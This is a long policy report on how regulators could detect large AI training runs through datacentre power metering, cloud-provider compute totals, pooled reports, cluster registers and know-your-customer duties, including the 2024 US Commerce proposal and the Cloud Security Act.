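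A meter on the building's power supply would be far more practical. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the pulse that a large run produces when all its chips alternate between calculating and communicating, about once a second. The pulse drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so they used a tracking method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs within a five-minute window, with false alarms in 1 percent of windows. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

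One of the eight disguises tested defeated the tracker in most short windows. The tracker still caught at least 87 percent of those runs over a full day, and in small-scale experiments the developer needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to get the same result with the disguise. That much extra compute cancels much of the benefit of hiding a run. These findings all rest on simulated power data, and the tracker detects a regular rhythm in power use rather than training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle can set it off.

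Even if the classifiers become very good, the distinction between training and inference may stop being useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could happen as developers put more computation into answering requests and as fine-tuning becomes more powerful. The EU's counting rules already include the computation that generates private training data in a model's total, even though any meter would record it as inference. A provider that subtracted all inference from the customer's chip-hours would therefore get too low a total.

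### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers in AI regulation and assess how feasible each one is with existing technology.

| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects customers' models and data from theft and sabotage | Feasible against opportunistic attackers; inadequate against well-resourced experts |
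| Record keeper | Keeps information on customers and their use of chips | Highly feasible, and largely existing practice |
| Verifier | Checks who the customer is, what kind of work it runs and how much compute it uses | Feasible for the amount of compute; likely feasible for identity and for recognising large-scale training or inference; impossible for details of code and data without seeing them |
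| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off a customer's access to chips | Highly feasible for a whole account; impossible for one particular model without seeing code or data |

The later experiments support the cautious "likely" for recognising training. Measuring the amount of compute is "feasible" in that any provider can produce an estimate, but the worked example shows that the estimate may not decide the legal question. For that question, the provider is most useful for checking a figure the developer has already given. Heim and colleagues describe a provider that checks a developer's claim to have used its chips for several small models instead of one large one, finds that the claim doesn't match the actual pattern of use, and reports the mismatch.

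Enforcement needs less information than verification, since a provider can switch off an account without understanding what the customer is running. The provider could also refuse to supply enough chips for a very large run until the customer proves that it has notified the government. Heim and colleagues want the two roles kept apart, partly because a decision to cut off a customer may rest on evidence from elsewhere, such as law enforcement.

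The scheme is weakest when the provider gains from the customer's success. Some AI companies own their data centers, and some cloud providers have invested heavily in the developers they serve. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that both sides in such cases have an incentive to agree on a false report, and they suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. A meter under the regulator's control would also be worth its cost in these cases.

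### The confidentiality objection

Customers have good reasons to dislike being measured. A report of total compute reveals that a company is training something large, and roughly how large, which its competitors would like to know. More detailed readings reveal more about the model. *Energon* (2025) shows that transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, produce different patterns of power use on a data-center chip depending on their size and design, so a power trace can help identify the model. Gargiulo and Kulp point to earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. The data a provider collects for a regulator would also be valuable to thieves.

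Foreign customers also worry that a government might use the provider's access for its own purposes. Heim and colleagues mention China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires companies to assist the state, and the US CLOUD Act of 2018, passed after the US government had trouble obtaining data that American providers stored abroad. They also note that privacy laws mainly protect individuals, while the customers in question are a few large companies. This makes it easier for monitoring to comply with the law, but it doesn't protect the customers' trade secrets.

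To protect customers' privacy, the provider could keep the detailed readings to itself and give the regulator only a total for each customer and period, or report nothing unless it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The idea of using aggregates predates the current rules. In *Detecting fraudulent activity in a cloud using privacy-friendly data aggregates* (2014), Solanas, Hernandez-Castro and Dutta used billing data to find customers who were mining Bitcoin or attacking other computers, and chose that data because it intruded little on customers. Avellar and Grunewald class even their audit of compute totals as "relatively invasive", and would limit it to heavy users in places with a high risk of prohibited uses.

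When an aggregate total straddles the threshold, someone has to examine more detailed data to tell which side it falls on. The provider could run the classifier itself and pass on only the result. It may also be able to discard most of the raw data, since Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier did almost as well at 1/256 of the original sampling rate. Providers would still need to find out how much the reduced recording reveals about the model before promising customers confidentiality.

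Alternatively, the customer could prove what it did. Recent chips, including the H100, have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that hides code and data from the machine's owner and can issue signed statements about what ran inside it. A customer could use one to show that it ran a particular safety test or used a given amount of compute, without handing over the model. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that proofs about training runs in particular needed more work, and that nobody had fully validated the method in commercial use.

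An operator could also account for all its chip time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which the operator declares what its chips did and a verifier re-runs samples of the work to check that the results match. If the verified work used nearly all the chips' capacity, too little would be left for a hidden training run. The repeated calculations mentioned earlier complicate this because they create a gap between declared and actual use even when the operator is hiding nothing. To protect confidentiality, the verifier would also need somewhere secure to re-run the samples.

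The most ambitious proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would have the hardware count the computation. A secure processor alongside each AI chip would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. The next processor would add its own share and pass the receipt on, so the finished weights would carry a total for the whole run. The EU's cumulative rule requires this kind of total for each model, which a bill can't provide because it covers only a rental. The receipts would also remove the need to guess utilisation and number format.

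The count of computation is complete only if it covers data brought in from outside the cluster, since earlier computation may have produced that data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes logging the amount of all such data along with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that identifies the data without disclosing it. The log would be small, at about 30 megabytes for a million sources. The processors are a bigger obstacle, because the approach is still in early design and the chips that developers rent today don't support it.

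## Tracking use below the threshold: lower triggers, running totals and shared reports

Chips that attach a computation receipt to a model's weights would reveal the total for a split run, but nobody can rent such chips yet. For now, the evidence is spread across the records of separate cloud providers. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and rents a third of the computation from each of three providers. Each provider supplies 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 1,300 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. If the law required providers to report only customers who passed 10^25 FLOP, none of the three would have to report this developer.

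To make such a run visible, researchers have proposed lower reporting triggers, running totals for each customer, pooled reports and a register of computing clusters. These measures work best together, and some do very little alone.

### A lower trigger

If a law's main threshold is T and a lower level, t, triggers a report, a run can reach T without any report only if it is split into more than T/t parts, each below t. With T at 10^25 and t at 10^24, that means more than ten parts. In the example, all three providers would have to report.

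The size of this obstacle depends on how many companies can supply part of a training run. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run. If only those companies could host a tenth of one, a ratio of ten would be enough, because the developer would run out of providers. But about 290 H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and a much smaller company can supply that many. The reporting duty therefore has to cover every provider able to supply t, and each provider also has to link accounts that belong to the same customer.

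Splitting work among providers gives the authorities more chances to detect a problem. If each of ten providers has an independent 20 percent chance of spotting a problem with its part, the developer has only about an 11 percent chance of getting past all ten. The true chance is probably higher, because providers that use the same test will tend to make the same mistakes.

Lowering the trigger brings in more customers whose work is of no regulatory interest. At the rental price of $1.80 an hour used earlier, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.25 million. A trigger of 10^23 would apply to anyone who spends at least $125,000, which probably includes a good number of university groups. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 as a first filter for a main threshold of 10^26, a ratio of one hundred. If the regulator lowers the main threshold T as algorithms improve, it must also lower the trigger t to keep the same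 ratio.

### Running totals and early warnings

A trigger also needs a rule about what to add up. If the provider looked at each rental contract separately, a customer with five contracts would never appear as one large user. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that providers keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing an identity check would lose access.

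Egan and Heim expect the warnings to go off rarely. Purchases this large cost tens of millions of dollars and usually involve a sales team, because customers have to reserve thousands of scarce chips in advance. The provider therefore knows about most large orders before it delivers them. They also think customers fall into two groups, with most using very little compute and a few using far more than the threshold. If so, a customer whose total falls between the two groups is unusual, and the provider has some reason to ask why.

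Against splitting, a warning is simply a lower trigger, and the T/t arithmetic applies to it. A warning at 50 percent works whenever a developer divides a run between two providers, because at least one of them must supply half. In the three-way example each provider sees only 40 percent of the threshold and gets no warning. (The 80 percent warning adds nothing here. Its use is to leave time for checks before a customer crosses the line.)

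The regulator then has to choose the period that the running total covers. A typical frontier run takes about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist assume that a developer will want to finish within 18 months. They regard a scheme as "effectively safe" if it forces a hidden run to take three years or more, since by then other developers will have moved well ahead and the authorities will have had time to react. They therefore arrive at a limit on computing speed as well as on total compute. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in exactly three years takes about 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP per second, the output of roughly 260 H100s at 40 percent utilisation. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes about 2,600 H100s.

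But plenty of harmless work runs at that speed. A company answering chatbot requests on 300 H100s around the clock would pass 10^25 FLOP within three years without training anything. Counting compute over a shorter period would avoid flagging that company but would miss slow training runs. This matters in the EU because its cumulative count has no time limit, so a model that took three years to train still needs a notification.

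### Adding up reports from different providers

Even with a low trigger, the three providers in the example would each report only 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so somebody has to combine the reports. Seferis and Fist propose that providers send the key figures on large workloads to a central body or to each other, with identifiers in place of customers' legal names.

If the providers exchange the figures among themselves, they may break competition law, because a list of who is renting how much would tell each of them a lot about its rivals' best customers. Egan and Heim cite as a precedent a statement by the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cybersecurity threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Cloud providers have no such assurance about compute totals, so Egan and Heim want official guidance or, if necessary, protection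 by statute. They also suggest a cryptographic technique called *private set intersection*, which lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Two providers could discover that they share a customer and exchange totals for that customer alone. Reporting to a regulator instead avoids most of the antitrust problem, though the regulator then holds a very sensitive list.

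*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) finds that whether monitoring customers is lawful under the US Constitution depends largely on the kind of information collected. A duty to report objective figures, such as the processing power used or the length of a run, is probably lawful, because customers have a weaker claim to privacy over figures they have already passed to the provider in the ordinary course of business. Forcing a provider to decrypt a customer's data may be an unconstitutional search, and forcing it to write decryption tools is probably compelled speech.

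By that standard, adding up totals is the safest requirement a government could impose. A US draft rule of January 2024 would have gone further by requiring cloud providers to report when foreign customers trained large models that could aid malicious cyber activity. Chip-hours don't show a provider what a model can do, and Lu notes that the draft didn't say how anyone would determine it.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites an objection that identifying cloud customers conflicts with privacy rules, and expresses doubt that providers could lawfully and affordably monitor customers' activities on the scale required. The doubt about monitoring mainly concerns searching customers' activities for misuse, which is much more intrusive than adding up their bills. The privacy objection also applies to pooled totals, because they will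 be wrong unless every provider uses the same identifier for the same customer.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends that, rather than rely on identifiers, a verifier assume a single actor might be coordinating all of a cloud provider's many customers. This makes sense for checking a treaty, because a government could be organising the deception. A domestic regulator can't use it as a reporting rule, because any large provider's customers together exceed every existing threshold.

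### Searching the pooled records for a split run

Seferis and Fist also describe how a regulator or provider could search the records once they exist. Their paper, presented at the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, rests on five assumptions: there are few frontier providers; those providers can measure workloads without reading customers' code or data, identify customers, and share reports; and developers are in a hurry. The paper covers three kinds of evasion: running the parts of a job one after another, running them at the same time while exchanging updates, and disguising training as another kind of work.

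The search has two stages. In the first, the provider asks the customer to declare what each workload is for and accepts the answer if it is "training". Otherwise, the provider checks three figures against set limits: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A workload above all three limits counts as training, and a workload above only one or two counts as potential training.

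The second stage covers all of a customer's workloads that might be training. It adds up workloads that ran one after another and workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, then considers the two kinds together. Inspectors look into the customer if a combined total reaches the legal threshold or the combined speed exceeds the limit. In the example, each of the three parts exceeds 10^24 FLOP, the parts exchange data, and their sum of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP leads to an inspection. Read literally, the method examines every possible subset of a customer's workloads, and 30 workloads have about a billion subsets. A provider could first add up all the workloads and stop there if the total was low.

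The amount of data exchanged is the most distinctive signal. Copies of a model that train in parallel normally share their updates after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each exchange is about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 20 petabytes over 100,000 steps. Researchers have found ways to communicate about 500 times less, which would still leave 40 terabytes. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a large and regular flow between providers, and they would set the limit several orders of magnitude below the normal amount. But they don't measure how much data ordinary customers move, so it is hard to tell how much such a flow would stand out.

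They argue that a customer can disguise a workload with fake activity but can't remove the computation that training needs, so a large enough job will exceed the limits whatever it looks like. They concede one failure, which is training whose parts hardly need to communicate. When they wrote, experiments with infrequent communication had used four servers with eight H100s each and models of up to a billion parameters, about a thousandth of frontier scale. They recommend that governments follow this research closely, and think that checks built into the hardware may become necessary if it succeeds. They set aside the danger of people removing safety training from openly released models, which takes too little compute for any of these limits to matter.

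They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement". The paper supports the claim of feasibility better than the claim of practicality. It reports no tests on real or simulated workloads and no error rates, and it gives no numerical value for most of the limits. They regard getting governments to cooperate as the main obstacle, and their whole method depends on that cooperation when a developer uses providers in several countries.

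Rahman and Tajdari object that the argument fails if individual providers can't reliably recognise training on their own chips. That seems a little too strong, because the first stage selects customers by size and speed and would include a large disguised job anyway. An unreliable classifier would, however, leave the inspectors with no good way to shorten the list of customers. That list could be very long because, as the rule stands, a customer who rented 3,000 H100s for one day would exceed the speed limit calculated above for 10^26 FLOP after performing only about a thousandth of that total. The argument from communication is also weaker if Rahman is right that dispersed hardware can support very large runs.

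Other signals could help to shorten the list. In a 2025 game-theoretic analysis of the problem, the US research organisation RAND proposed measuring the share of a chip's instructions that are *multiply-accumulate* operations, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. These operations multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum, and neural networks consist largely of such steps. A high share would help to separate AI from, say, a weather simulation. It would do less to separate training from inference, since both rely on the same arithmetic. According to the same RAND analysis, customer checks need not depend on a compute threshold at all, because their value comes from measurements that reveal who the user is and what it intends. On that view, a provider could investigate a suspicious customer however much compute it used, and t would determine only when a report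 is compulsory.

### Registering small clusters

A regulator could also keep a list of every cluster above a certain size. The most far-reaching version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superhuman AI. In 2025 its technical governance team proposed an international agreement that would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A coalition of states led by the United States and China would then monitor their use. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises the proposal.

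The registration threshold of 16 H100s is a very low limit on capacity. The US export rule of November 2026 sets its limit at about 750 H100s, 47 times higher. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would need about 50 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The threshold is so low because of the same T/t argument, applied here to chips instead of operations. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 18 months takes about 5,300 H100s, so anyone who wanted to keep it off the register would need more than 330 separate clusters, along with the staff, power and network connections to run them as one.

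Unlike the other designs, registration would let the regulator identify all providers, as well as companies that own chips but do not rent them out. Like any capacity threshold, it would not measure how the chips are used. Sixteen H100s cost about $250,000 a year to rent, so the register would include many laboratories and small firms whose work is unrelated to frontier AI.

How much of that burden is reasonable depends on the register's purpose. MIRI proposed it as part of a halt to the development of superhuman AI, where a single missed project could defeat the agreement. A government that only wants developers to notify it about large models can afford to miss some projects and set the threshold much higher. MIRI now thinks that even its original plan for a halt did not deal adequately with training spread over many clusters.

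### False alarms

Suppose 100,000 customers rent AI chips in a country and 20 of them are carrying out runs that the regulator would want to know about. The providers apply a test that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless customers:

99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

If the test finds all 20 real cases, they make up 2 percent of the 1,020 flags. At two working days per inquiry, the regulator would need more than nine person-years to finish one round.

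A false-alarm rate of 1 percent isn't pessimistic. Kimpson and colleagues accepted that rate for each five-minute window of power data, even though a day contains many windows. Over a full day, their false-alarm rate was only 0.1 percent per run. If a test for cloud customers matched that daily rate and the 87 percent detection they reported for the hardest disguise, it would find about 17 of the 20 runs and raise 100 false alarms. That is much better than with a 1 percent rate, but six in seven flags would still be wrong.

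Testing fewer customers helps more than slightly improving the test, so Heim and colleagues want providers to filter by size first. The table is based on the same 1 percent error rate and the assumption that all 20 real cases pass the filter.

| Customers tested | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (no filter) | About 1,000 | 2% |
| 5,000 | About 50 | 29% |
| 500 | About 5 | 81% |

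A reporting trigger is this kind of filter, and the table shows the drawback of setting it too low. But the assumption that all 20 cases pass the filter holds only if it uses totals pooled across providers, because a run split among several providers looks small to each one. The first step should therefore be to add up each customer's use across providers, followed by selecting the large totals and then trying to find out what the chips were doing.

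A provider that ran the test every month would keep producing flags, but many would be for the same customers, whose ordinary work resembles training. The regulator could clear such a customer once and look again only if its pattern of use changed.

### How many models to expect

The 20 runs in the example are an assumption. The best available guide to a regulator's actual workload is the forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The ranges are 90 percent intervals.

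| Training compute | Publicly available models, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 103 to 306 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 | 81 |

The median implies about 135 new models above 10^25 in 44 months, or three a month, and the top of the range implies about six a month. The forecast predicts more new models each year, so later months would be busier than these averages. A specialised office could handle that many notifications, but thoroughly reviewing each model's safety would take far more staff.

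The number of regulated models could be lower than these figures, because some of the models will never reach the EU market, some only generate images or video and so may fall outside the Act, and some came out before the duties began. It could also be higher, because the forecast leaves out modified versions of existing models, which can count as new ones, and relies on a database of notable models that misses some less prominent ones. The largest uncertainty is probably the growth rate of compute used for AI, which Kumar and Manning assume is about 4.1-fold a year. This is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They say the weighting is subjective.

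Cloud providers would see many more large compute totals than there are large models. Under the forecast's assumptions, training released models takes 40 percent of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 and 30 percent in the following two years. The rest goes to answering requests, experiments and other work. Providers would therefore measure, on average, about three times as much computation as was used to train the released models.

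The forecast also allows a rough estimate of how many models a lower trigger would add. Kumar and Manning found that models ten times larger receive, as a group, between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute, so each tenfold band of size contains about as many models as the next. The forecast's medians put 84 models between 10^25 and 10^26, so lowering the trigger to 10^24 might add a similar number, or somewhat more because the database misses smaller models. That increase is manageable, but models just below a threshold seem to be about as common as models just above it, which counts against Egan and Heim's expectation that few customers would be near the threshold.

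A threshold could instead move with the frontier. The median forecast is that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. The workload would be much easier to plan for, but someone would need to tell providers the current threshold, and a model dangerous enough to regulate in one year would drop out of the rule a few years later without being any safer.

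### What governments have adopted

Neither the EU nor the US federal government has put into force a rule for cloud providers that uses any of these designs to find large training runs, though some existing or former rules come close.

| Design | Nearest official rule | Status of the design |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trigger | The EU treats models above about 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose, with lighter duties for their developers | Proposal |
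| Running total with warnings | EU developers should monitor their own compute use | Proposal |
| Pooled reports | The US draft rule of January 2024 would have sent reports on foreign customers' large training runs to the Commerce Department | Proposal |
| Cluster register | Executive Order 14110 required reports on large computing clusters | Proposal; the order is **revoked** |

The EU rules in the table apply to developers, who already know their own totals. The US draft rule came closest to making cloud providers report, but it covered only foreign customers and applied only once the provider had recognised a large training run, so it would have done little about a run split into parts that each looked ordinary. The new export rule on remote access uses a capacity threshold, so it does not depend on how much computation each customer has done in the past.

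Pooled totals are only as accurate as the providers' knowledge of who their customers are. CNAS (2026), a US security policy think tank, reported in June that American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify customers' identities or to share what they knew with the government. It thought they probably collected some information on their largest customers, but did not consider this a substitute for a formal system of verification and reporting.

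## Identifying the customer: know-your-customer duties for cloud providers

In the example of a run split among three providers, the regulator can combine the three reports of 4 × 10^24 FLOP only if they name the same customer. If they name three different companies, the regulator sees three mid-sized customers and has no reason to add them together. Better measurement wouldn't help, because the figures are already correct.

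Identity matters even more for export controls, because a provider cannot learn from measurements of its chips where a customer's parent company is headquartered.

Banks have long had know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which require them to identify each customer and, if the customer is a company, its *beneficial owner*. This is the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if the account is in another name.

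### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government make KYC compulsory for companies that supply very large amounts of compute. The duties would begin at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, then one of the largest models. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so a customer at that level could handle some paperwork. The scheme mainly targets cloud providers but could be extended to hardware suppliers and companies that train on their own chips. It would cover American customers as well as foreign ones.

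A company approaching the threshold would give the provider its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of directors and board members. It would also give the date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of key staff and every beneficial owner. The provider would check these details against official registries, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into any subletting. It would then watch for changes, such as usage that looks like training when the customer had said it was running a finished model.

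Most of this information would stay with the provider. It would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government, and the reports would go to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Possible warning signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list, or on the Entity List of foreign parties that need a license to receive certain US goods
- owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern
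- large flows of data to or from such a country
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for far more compute than developers typically use for the leading models.

The last of these could easily flag an ordinary frontier developer, because the largest training runs grow so fast. That may be intended, since Egan and Heim also want the government to get early warning of sudden advances.

A customer's identity should be easy to verify, because companies already keep this information for their banks. The customer's stated purpose is harder to check without looking at its code or data. The provider could compare that purpose with the type of cluster the customer ordered and how the chips are connected.

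Under this scheme, a full identity check begins when a customer's running total nears the threshold (hence the warnings at 50 and 80 percent), but the provider can't calculate that total until it knows which accounts belong to the customer. Egan and Heim leave the task of linking accounts to the provider's own fraud prevention. They also recommend a light check on every IaaS customer and a full investigation of only the largest, which deals with the problem better. They suggested basing the light check on an existing executive order, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule based on that order.

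### The proposed rule of January 2024

President Trump issued that order, number 13984, on the last full day of his first term, in January 2021. It responded to foreign hackers who rented American servers, used them for attacks, and moved to new ones before investigators could obtain records. President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 added AI training as a concern and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on 29 January, proposed a single rule to carry out both orders. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that the rule's duties would have applied in addition to existing export controls and sanctions.

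Every US provider of IaaS would have needed a written *customer identification program*. The provider would have started by collecting each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. The requirement would have covered free trials as well as paid accounts, with no minimum amount of compute.

The provider would then determine whether the customer or any beneficial owner was foreign. The proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer, or who exercises substantial control over it. The provider would have to verify foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, with documents or by other means, until it could form a "reasonable belief" about who they were. The program would also have to state what would happen when verification failed, for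 example whether the provider would refuse the account or monitor it while trying again.

Providers would keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. Each year they would certify to the Commerce Department that the program was up to date and state how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. A provider that followed good security practices against abuse could apply for an exemption.

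US resellers counted as providers and had the same duties. Foreign resellers were to be covered through their US providers, which could sell to a foreign reseller only if it ran an identification program of the same standard. The provider had to give the Department a copy of that program within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that the reseller was not applying the program, it had 30 days to end the relationship.

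### Reports on AI training, and special measures

The proposal's rule on AI training was the part closest to compute thresholds. A provider would have to tell the Department when it had "knowledge" that a transaction could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity, such as finding weaknesses in software. The provider would report the existence of the training run and the customer's identifying and payment details. Foreign resellers would send the same report to their US provider, which would pass it on to the Department.

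"Knowledge" is defined broadly here, much as it is in US export law. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, which the authorities can infer if someone consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider that leased thousands of chips to a foreign AI company for months could not safely rely on never having asked what they were for. But the definition does not by itself require a provider to examine every customer's workload. Fortune (2024) described the proposal as requiring providers to "actively investigate" foreign clients, which seems to overstate what it requires for workloads.

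The Department had not yet decided which models the duty would cover. It planned to publish technical conditions, possibly including an amount of training compute, and to update them as the technology changed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. Providers would arguably have found that version easier to apply, because they can estimate a model's size but not its abilities.

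The proposal also gave the Secretary of Commerce two *special measures*. One would ban or set conditions on accounts for people in a foreign country where a significant number of people used or resold US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The other would ban or set conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before using either measure, the Secretary would have to investigate, consult other departments, and consider whether it would put US providers at a serious competitive disadvantage. Violations of the rule could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

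Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had wider aims than stopping hackers. In remarks quoted in GZERO Media's *Enter the cloud wars*, she said the government did not want China using American cloud services to train models, and that export controls on chips had to account for chips in American data centers. But training a model on rented chips would not have been enough to trigger a special measure, which required malicious cyber activity. Under the rule, the government would mainly have learned who was renting.

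### What became of the proposal

The CNAS report shows that the proposal had not produced a binding duty by June 2026. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, but this affected only some parts of the proposal because Order 13984 is a separate order.

| Part of the proposal | Source | Effect of revoking Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign customers | Order 13984 | None |
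| Special measures | Order 13984 | None |
| Identity checks by foreign resellers | Order 14110 | The explicit instruction is gone |
| Reports on AI training | Order 14110 | The instruction is gone |

The third row is less clear-cut than the fourth. Order 13984 calls for procedures to verify foreign "sub-lessees" of US cloud services, so the Department might be able to justify some checks on a reseller's customers under that order alone. The order has no similar wording to support the reports on AI training. A final rule that relied only on Order 13984 would therefore help to establish who a foreign customer is, but would not require reports on what that customer trains.

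### The Cloud Security Act and voluntary reporting

A cloud provider may face legal risk if it reports a suspicious customer to the government. US law generally forbids companies to disclose a customer's content or records to the government, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The *Cloud Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would add exceptions to that law so that providers could voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced the bill with the Republican John Moolenaar on 30 June 2026, and the House referred it to its Judiciary Committee.

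The bill's sponsors describe it differently. Moolenaar says in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that it will require cloud platforms to verify who their users are. The bill's official title mentions only exceptions for notifications to the government, and Gottheimer's office presents the reports as voluntary. A provider that had never checked its customers could still report suspicions, but it would have fewer grounds for suspecting anyone.

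Gottheimer had earlier drafted a compulsory version for the U.S. House of Representatives. The January 2026 draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, would have required the Commerce Department to issue rules within 180 days. Providers would have had to verify foreign customers and, if a customer was associated with a listed type of foreign entity, share the result with the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency. Although the draft's title concerns the training of AI models, it would have banned customers only for malicious cyber activity, the same trigger as in the 2024 special measures.

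Voluntary reports can work well as tips but still be nearly useless for adding up a customer's compute. Suppose each of the three providers in the split run independently has a 50 percent chance of reporting the customer. The regulator then has an 87.5 percent chance of receiving at least one report, which may be enough to open an inquiry. But any two reports add up to only 8 × 10^24, so the regulator needs all three to get a total above 10^25. The chance of receiving all three is 12.5 percent. Even as tips, voluntary reports depend on a provider finding something suspicious in a third of a run, which may look ordinary.

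Commercial incentives probably make the real chance of a report lower than one half, because a provider that reports a large customer may lose it to a competitor that does not report. Making reports compulsory removes that disadvantage, at least among providers under the same law, and lets the regulator treat a missing report as a possible violation.

A legal duty has little effect if nobody enforces it, as the history of US banking shows. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, as did evasive behavior by customers. They conclude that a compute regulator should be willing from the start to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations, and they suggest rewarding employees who report their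 company's breaches.

The law could also combine the two kinds of report. It could require providers to report a few objective facts, such as the verified owner and the total compute above a set level, and permit them to report anything else that worried them. The voluntary reports would need the kind of legal protection the Cloud Security Act offers.

### Cost and competitiveness

The Commerce Department had asked for views on identity checks in September 2021, more than two years before it published the draft rule, and received 21 comments. Most commenters expected substantial compliance costs, and some thought the effort would be wasted because skilled attackers would get around the checks. Providers normally asked new customers for an email address and a means of payment, but they collected no standard set of information.

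The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to the complaint about cost by letting each provider design its own program around its services and customers. It left out national identity numbers, which commenters had considered too burdensome to verify, and allowed US resellers to adopt their supplier's program. It also believed that many providers already collected most of the required information. These concessions make the checks cheaper, but two providers may end up with records of different quality on the same customer, which would make the records harder to match.

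Egan and Heim's simpler reply is that only a few customers of a few large providers would reach their threshold, and that companies such as Microsoft and Google can afford the staff. Microsoft had itself called for KYC in AI. Egan and Heim report that financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime in the United States alone. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of their scheme, because banks have to check ordinary account holders, while a compute provider would investigate only customers spending tens of millions of dollars.

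The number of such customers has probably grown since 2023, but Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that it will stay manageable. The reply does not ease concerns about the cost of the 2024 proposal, though, because that proposal covered every foreign account, including free trials. The cost of the tiered version falls between the two and depends almost entirely on how much the light check requires.

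The other main objection is that foreign customers will switch to providers based outside the United States. Commenters raised this about the special measures in particular. Egan and Heim accept that a scheme run by the United States alone could drive away the customers who value privacy most and, over time, weaken the country's position in cloud computing. They propose getting allied governments to adopt the same checks, if necessary by threatening to withhold American chips.

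That answer is reasonable for frontier training, where a customer needs thousands of scarce chips and few providers can supply them. It is much weaker for the small accounts that the 2024 proposal also covered, because a foreign business that only wants an ordinary server can choose from many providers. Competition is therefore also a good reason to ask little of small customers and a lot of very large ones.

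Some commenters also wanted assurance that collecting data on customers in Europe would comply with the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. The Department replied that the information was either not protected or fell under an exemption. CNAS observes that providers probably know something about their largest customers, which suggests that collecting the data is less of a legal obstacle than passing it to a government.

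### Resellers and shell companies

The 2024 proposal made resellers responsible for verifying their customers' identities, but a reseller loses the sale when it turns a customer away. The cloud provider had to act when it received evidence that a reseller had failed to do these checks, but the Department only asked for comments on whether to require audits that might produce such evidence.

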